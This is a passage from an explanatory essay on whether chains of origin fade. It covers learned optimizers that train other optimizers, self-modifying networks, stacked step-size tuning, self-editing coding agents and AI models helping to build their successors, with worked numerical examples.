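After ten links, the difference is about 0.03. As the series gets longer, the probability approaches β/(1 − α + β), which is two thirds, whether or not the first ancestor had the trait. In an endless series, which has no first ancestor, the probability would be exactly two thirds.

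The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that this was impossible. He thought that something must be certain if anything is to be probable, because an endless series of probabilities would multiply to zero. With α at 0.9, he would be multiplying 0.9 by itself forever. But Lewis left out β, the chance of having the trait without inheriting it. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake and admitted it when Hans Reichenbach wrote to him in 1949. Lewis was not persuaded, and in 1952 he doubted that anyone could prove that such a series leads to a number other than zero. Reichenbach died the next year without publishing a proof, but the formula above provides one.

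The first ancestor's influence does not always fade. If α is 1 and β is 0, then α − β is 1, and the first ancestor matters as much after a million links as after one. The borrowed sugar and Priest's row of objects are examples. Leibniz and Schaffer are right about such properties. Campbell and Dennett in effect answer that β is above zero for purpose, because purposeful things can come from things without purposes.

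When α and β vary from link to link, the start's influence is the product of α − β over all the links, and it may fade only partly. In an example from Atkinson and Peijnenburg, links further back are closer to perfect copying, and half of the start's influence remains however long the series gets. Some influence remains in this way only if α approaches 1 and β approaches 0 quickly enough.

Closing the series into a circle gives the same result as continuing it forever. If the nth ancestor in the formula is the original bacterium again, P(q) appears on both sides, and solving for it gives two thirds. With α at 1 and β at 0, the equation reduces to P(q) = P(q), which leaves the value undetermined, just as the step size was undetermined when the two optimizers copied it from each other.

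One could object that an endless series still leaves something to explain, since the probability of two thirds comes entirely from α and β, and those must have an explanation too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that one can ask about them. But α and β describe what happens at a link in the series and are not further ancestors with the trait. Researchers can measure them by counting how many daughters have the trait, without tracing any bacterium's family back to the beginning.

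The influence of the starting value also fades in the worked example's meta-training, which involves no probabilities. Once φ is close to 0.318, each step with a meta-step size of 0.01 leaves about 69% of the remaining distance to that value. Ten such steps leave about 2.5%, so their starting value hardly matters.

The formula is about traits, and existence works differently. A bacterium can't exist if its mother never existed, so β is zero. If the first ancestor never lived, the probability that the bacterium exists is therefore zero, however many links separate them. VeLO wouldn't exist if life had never begun, but this explains almost nothing about why VeLO lowers the loss just before the end of a run.

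The series behind a real learned optimizer may also be too short for the influence of its start to fade much. The researchers who designed it are only a link or two away, and some of their decisions, such as what to score, reach the optimizer almost unchanged. In a series of five links with α at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the influence of the start is still 0.17.

Even so, the formula gives a reason to stop tracing the chain without having reached its end. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest deciding in advance how much accuracy one needs. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.2, someone who needs the probability of the trait to within 0.05 can stop after nine links, because nothing further back could change it by more than about 0.04. Someone who needs it only to within 0.2 can stop after five.

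## Learners that train themselves and optimizers stacked on optimizers

Adam, a hand-written optimizer, trained VeLO, so only one link separated the finished rule from something people had designed. Several groups have tried to use a learned optimizer at this top level too.

### A finished optimizer trains new ones

The simplest replacement for Adam is a learned optimizer that already works. Two years before VeLO, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, used Adam to meta-train an optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks. They then used this optimizer instead of Adam to adjust the meta-parameters φ of new, randomly initialized optimizers. Over 10,000 updates, the new optimizers improved about as fast as they did under Adam.

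Metz and colleagues compare this to a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into machine instructions. But something else had to translate the compiler's first version, just as Adam had to train the first optimizer here.

The result is impressive because none of the 6,000 tasks involved training an optimizer. The optimizer in the worked example fails to train another optimizer on the original meta-training loss J. With its step size of 0.318, it converges only on losses with a steepness below about 6.3, and J has a steepness of about 31 near its minimum. If the new optimizer starts at φ = 0.1, the first update takes its φ to 2.76, and the next moves it much further away. Dividing J by 20 beforehand lowers the steepness to about 1.6, and the new φ then settles at 0.318.

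When Metz and colleagues used their learned optimizer to train new optimizers, the new ones got worse if training continued beyond 10,000 updates. The learned optimizer had itself been meta-trained on runs of 10,000 steps, and Metz and colleagues suggest that it would have needed longer ones. So the run length that people chose for its meta-training affected how well it could train other optimizers.

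People also chose the tasks, the optimizer's design, the amount of computing and the method of estimating gradients. Even the score depended on hand-written rules, because Metz and colleagues scaled each task's loss by the best loss a baseline optimizer had reached. The experiment lengthened the chain of origins, which still includes Adam.

### Ten random optimizers

A year later, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam. They started with ten learned optimizers whose φ was random, and had them train each other. Population-based training, the copying scheme that Krueger and colleagues used with their prisoner's dilemma agents, supervised the process:

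1. Each optimizer gets a random member of the population as its trainer, which updates its φ.
2. About every three hours, the program picks two optimizers and tests them on 100 tasks.
3. It keeps the φ of the better one, along with the trainer that this optimizer was using.
4. With a probability of 50%, it switches to a different random trainer. With a probability of 10%, it draws a new unroll length of 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps.

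The training ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours. At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly, because their trainers were random too. After some days they matched Adam when it used one learning rate for all tasks, and by the end they beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned for each task. Those tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so we can't infer much from the comparison about how the optimizers would do on other kinds of tasks.

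The worked example can train itself in a similar way if φ serves as its own meta-step size. With J divided by 20 again, the update is

φ ← φ − φJ′(φ)/20

where J′ is the slope of J. From a start of 0.001, φ goes to 0.0027, 0.0071, 0.018, 0.043 and 0.086. The fifth step is about 25 times as large as the first because the optimizer has become better at training, including at training itself. If the meta-step size had stayed at its initial value, φ would have reached only about 0.009.

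But φ then slows down and settles at 0.318, just as it did under ordinary meta-training, and the optimizer overshoots on the steep task by the same 27%. Self-training changed the path φ took, but the two tasks, the score and the unroll length, all chosen by a person, still determined its final value.

The example also shows why a population of optimizers helps. If φ starts at −0.001, every update moves uphill, and self-training moves φ to −0.0027 and then further below zero. If φ starts at exactly zero, it never moves. An optimizer with a negative or zero φ cannot repair itself, but if the population is compared on real tasks, an optimizer with a positive φ would replace it. Metz and colleagues also say that the population stabilized training.

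They describe the process as free of hand-designed optimizers, which is true of the rules that change φ. But people wrote the rule that selects which variants to keep, copy or run longer. This selection rule is a level of its own, with the test results as its signal. People also fixed the tasks, the computing budget and the optimizers' architecture. The architecture was based on the 2020 design, which supplies running averages of past gradients, so it still used ideas from hand-written optimizers.

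### A network that rewrites all its weights

An optimizer that trains another optimizer is still separate from it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without that separation by letting a network change every one of its own weights. Each layer has a weight matrix W, which turns an input x into four outputs:

y, k, q, β = Wψ(x)

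Here y is the layer's ordinary output, such as a choice of action. The key k and the query q are two addresses that the layer looks up in itself, and β sets the learning rates. The layer then updates its weights:

W ← W + σ(β)[ψ(Wψ(q)) − ψ(Wψ(k))] ⊗ ψ(k)

The function ψ squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and σ squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another. The update moves the layer's response to the key toward its response to the query. Suppose one entry of the response is 0.6 for the query and 0.2 for the key, the learning rate is 0.5, and one entry of the key is 0.5. The weight connecting that key entry to that response entry then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Since W also produces the next k, q and β, each change to W affects how it will change later.

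A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights but only 32 activations, so it can't set each weight with its own activation. Multiplying each number in one list of 32 by each number in another gives 1,024 changes, one for each weight. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that any network that updates all its variables has to reuse some of them in this way.

Hope modifies itself in a similar way, but meta-training sets its starting state. Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to avoid that. Their alternative, fitness monotonic execution, runs one random network for 1,000 steps while the network keeps changing itself. The program stores the result and then picks a stored network to run next, strongly favoring those with a higher average reward. Successive copies differ because of randomness in the actions and the environment. The method computes no gradients and adds no noise to the weights.

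The first test was a two-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the program had found a network that always chose the rewarded arm. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well, so this task was too easy to show that self-modification helps.

The cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, gave better evidence. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing with tuned noise, and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber infer that the program had selected good ways to modify itself as well as to balance the pole. Their inference is plausible because hill climbing differed only in replacing the self-modifications with noise, but 100 steps is a modest result on an easy task.

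In the final test, the better arm of the bandit changed at random times. Networks that received the reward as an input switched arms when the payouts changed, but networks without that input did not adapt. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with frozen recurrent networks when they removed the reward.

### Can a fixed network do the same?

Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that a network that rewrites its weights can't compute anything that a network with fixed weights and enough memory could not, which explains the similarity to frozen networks. For any self-modifying network, one can build a larger network that stores all the first network's weights in its memory. At each step, the larger network reads those weights, works out what the first network would do, and writes the changed weights back to memory. Its own weights never change, but it gives the same outputs as the first network for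 every sequence of inputs.

The reverse is easier to show, because a network with fixed weights and a changing memory is a self-modifying network in which some variables stay fixed.

So "it rewrote its own weights" and "it learned in context with frozen weights" can describe the same behavior, and which is true depends on where the designers put the changing numbers. This also weakens the idea that self-modification removes the fixed level, because the weights that do the simulating are fixed in the larger network, and the original network applies an update formula that it can't change.

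The difference matters when nobody meta-trains the starting weights, because a network with fixed weights must keep them, while a self-modifying network can replace them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge in a footnote that random fixed weights might still work if they allowed enough change in memory, but did not test this.

They also doubt whether their scheme, fitness monotonic execution, eliminates the meta-optimizer, and leave open whether it is itself a minimal one. They say it may not be one because an optimizer usually determines how a solution changes, whereas these networks produce their own changes. By the definition of a level used here, the scheme does count as a meta-optimizer, because it changes which networks run, uses their average reward as its signal, and acts every 1,000 steps. People wrote the scheme and chose the reward, the number of layers, the update formula and the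 size of the store.

It comes close to Campbell's account, in which variation and selective retention produce purposeful things. The reward, which came from the task designers, contains information about poles and bandits, but the selection rule contains none.

### Optimizers stacked on optimizers

Another approach keeps the hand-written rule but learns its settings. Gradient descent, for example, has a step size that someone has to choose. If a second gradient descent optimizer sets it instead, that optimizer needs a step size too, and so on. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) built such stacks and measured the effect of adding more optimizers.

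The update for the step size α takes only a few lines to derive. One step of gradient descent is

θ_new = θ_old − α g_old

where g_old is the gradient at θ_old. If α had been slightly larger, θ_new would have moved by −g_old times the difference. The loss at θ_new changes by g_new for each unit that θ moves, so the slope of the loss with respect to α is −g_new g_old. Moving α against this slope gives

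α ← α + κ g_new g_old

If two successive gradients have the same sign, the last step was too short and the step size α rises, but if the signs differ, the step overshot and α falls. With many weights, the rule multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The new setting κ is the step size for updating α.

On the steep task, the finished optimizer's first step moves θ from 1 to −0.271. The gradients before and after that step are 4 and −1.08, so with κ at 0.01, the step size drops from 0.318 to 0.274. The second step then takes θ to 0.026, compared with 0.073 with the step size fixed at 0.318. On the gentle task, the step size rises slightly, and θ ends at 0.461 instead of 0.466. Meta-training still explains the first overshoot on the steep task, but learning during the run explains why the second is much smaller than it would be with a fixed step size.

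Earlier researchers had derived this update by hand for plain gradient descent. Chandra and colleagues used automatic differentiation, which computes the slopes for more complicated optimizers and any number of levels. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to recognize handwritten digits in a single pass through the data.

| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Fresh run with the settings it learned |
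|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 0.01 | 77.48% | |
| The same, tuned by gradient descent | 88.35% | 88.81% |
| The same, tuned by Adam | 86.80% | 87.71% |
| Adam, usual settings | 91.09% | |
| Adam, tuned by two levels of gradient descent | 92.74% | 93.74% |
| Adam, tuned by Adam | 94.35% | 94.75% |

Tuning by gradient descent raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.145. The fresh runs did better because they had the good settings from the first step, while the stack needed part of the run to find them.

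Chandra and colleagues built taller stacks of gradient descent, gave every level the same initial step size, and varied that value to test how much it affected the result. Each extra level made the result roughly ten times less sensitive to the initial step size, until the curves coincided at five or six levels. Each level added a little time per step, and the total grew in proportion to the height of the stack, even with 50 levels.

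This worked only for initial values that were too small. Stacks of every height did badly with initial values above 100. Chandra and colleagues suggest that very large steps make the loss too noisy to learn from, whereas very small ones give a steady signal to increase the step size.

### What fades and what passes down unchanged

Three steps on the steep task, starting from θ = 1, show both effects in miniature.

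| Initial α | κ | θ after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 0.885 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.047 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.729 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about −204,000 |

When κ is 0.01, it hardly matters whether α starts at 0.01 or 0.001. But making κ ten times smaller leaves θ far from the minimum, and making it 100 times larger is disastrous. The second level therefore makes the starting value of α unimportant, but it introduces κ, whose value does matter. A third level that adjusts κ can do the same for the starting value of κ.

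The leveling off in Chandra and colleagues' experiment shows that the regress can matter less as it moves upward. If the initial settings are small, someone who has built six levels can ignore what should tune the sixth, because a seventh would change almost nothing. Similarly, in the series of bacteria, a distant ancestor's influence shrinks with every link. The evidence here is less direct, though, because Chandra and colleagues changed the initial values at every level together, not the top one alone.

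The initial values fade because every level corrects the one below it by the same loss, but no level corrects the loss itself. If a mistake in the labels put the minimum of the steep task at 1 instead of 0, the gradient that moves θ, the product of gradients that moves α, and whatever moves κ would all come from the mistaken loss. A stack that works would reach 1 more reliably than plain gradient descent, and adding levels would not bring it closer to 0. In terms of the fading formula, each link copies the objective perfectly, so the influence of the person who wrote it doesn't shrink.

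Other choices pass down too. Every level in these stacks judges a setting by the loss after the next step, and Wu and colleagues showed that this short horizon can favor step sizes that are too small. In Chandra and colleagues' brief test the step sizes went up, so the bias did no obvious harm. Adding higher levels would not have removed it, though, because they use the same horizon. Chandra and colleagues also had to add a constraint by hand to keep two of Adam's settings between 0 and 1, because the automatic updates could push them out of range and crash the program.

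### Coding agents that edit themselves

Stacked optimizers change numbers within a fixed program, but a language model can also rewrite the program. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies this to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a proposal for a machine that rewrites itself once it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests its changes instead. It picks an agent from an archive, has that agent modify its own code, measures the new agent's coding ability and adds the new agent to the archive.

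The agents can't modify the process that picks parents and tests their offspring, and a fixed, hand-written step tells each agent what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to remove that step in *Hyperagents*. They note that adding a higher system to improve it would only lead to an "infinite regress of meta-levels", so they combine the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that can edit all of itself.

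Zhang and colleagues tried this on paper review, where the program predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. The median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71 on unseen papers. This overstates the improvement, because the first program scored 0 for failing to give its answers in the required format. When they held fixed the part that makes changes, the median score stayed at 0. A version of the older system that people had customized for the task reached 0.59, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.71.

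Zhang and colleagues separated the two parts in a transfer experiment. They took programs that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for simulated robots, and gave these programs the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For 50 rounds, they froze the part of each program that makes changes.

| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median improvement in grading score |
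|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| The part that solves tasks | 0.10 |
| The part that makes changes | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit therefore came from an inherited way of making improvements, such as keeping notes on which changes had worked. In another experiment, the part that makes changes could edit itself, and the runs lasted 200 rounds. Programs with the inheritance scored 0.64 and programs that started from scratch scored 0.61, which is not a significant difference. With enough time and freedom to change, the second group had mostly caught up, so the origin of the improvement method mattered much less than it had at first.

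In these runs, Zhang and colleagues froze the language model that wrote all the edits. They also fixed the tasks, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They report early results on letting programs change that rule, and say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

Related systems use a different selection rule or modify themselves at a different time. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem. Selecting agents by their descendants' performance accounts for longer-term results than selecting them by their own scores, but people wrote both rules.

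### Learning rules from a language model

Language models can also propose learning rules for other systems. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write reinforcement learning update rules as working code. In each of ten generations, the model either rewrote one component of an existing rule or combined two rules. The researchers then used every candidate to train agents from scratch, five times in each of five environments, and good candidates replaced the weakest rules in the population.

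The researchers banned several standard techniques, including the kind of target that DQN uses, to see whether the models would come up with something new. The two best rules learn to predict what the environment will do, plan a few steps ahead, and train the agent on those plans. On a simulated swimmer, they scored 248 and 220, compared with 95 for the best hand-written algorithm in the comparison. On a simulated two-legged walker, they scored 1,604 and 1,298, while the best hand-written algorithm scored 4,595. These scores are from the best moment in each training run, which favors the new rules because agents trained with them often lost part of what they had learned by the end.

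Sygkounas and colleagues describe both rules as new combinations of known mechanisms. Their origin is therefore partly transmissive, like the borrowed sugar's, because the language model could supply planning and prediction only after people had written about them. The ban explains why the rules lack the standard techniques, but not where the replacements came from.

The choice of language model also affected the rules' fitness. With the same environments and selection rule, the best rules from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those from Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.37 to 0.47. Each model had only two runs, but the ranges are far apart. An origin explanation based only on the environments and the selection rule would not account for this difference. People fixed both, along with the agents' network, its optimizer (Adam again) and the number of generations.

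### Models that help build their successors

AI companies now use their models in much of the work that produces the next ones. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much this speeds up development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, estimated that the company's Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

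*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks. Some caution is reasonable, since people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The evaluation group METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how those conclusions follow. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

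As a rough calculation, suppose earlier models led a share p of the decisions behind every model. Someone picks a decision behind the newest model and, if an earlier model led it, picks a decision behind that model, and so on. On average, they pass through p/(1 − p) models before reaching a decision that a person led. If p is 0.26, the average is about 0.35 models, and most searches would end at the first decision. If p is 0.9, the average is nine. These figures overstate the length of the chain today, because p was much smaller until recently and the first models had no earlier models behind them.

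When a model's origins include earlier models, the chain is longer, but so far this has not changed where it ends. Every model in the chain got its abilities from training that goes back to human text, rewards and decisions, and the people behind those go back to natural selection.

The longer chain does change how clearly the early links show in the result. If each model reconsiders how to train its successor, the habits of the first researchers may fade, much as the starting point did in Zhang and colleagues' longer runs. An objective that every model copies unchanged would persist through any number of models. If people write the objective anew for each model, it is only one link away from that model, even when another model does all the other work.

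The chain of purposes could end somewhere other than with a person if programs copied themselves and came under natural selection, as organisms do. Their tendency to get copied would then have a function that no person intended, and explaining that function would not require going back to the people who wrote the first version. None of the systems described here works that way, because each keeps or discards its variants using a test that a person wrote.
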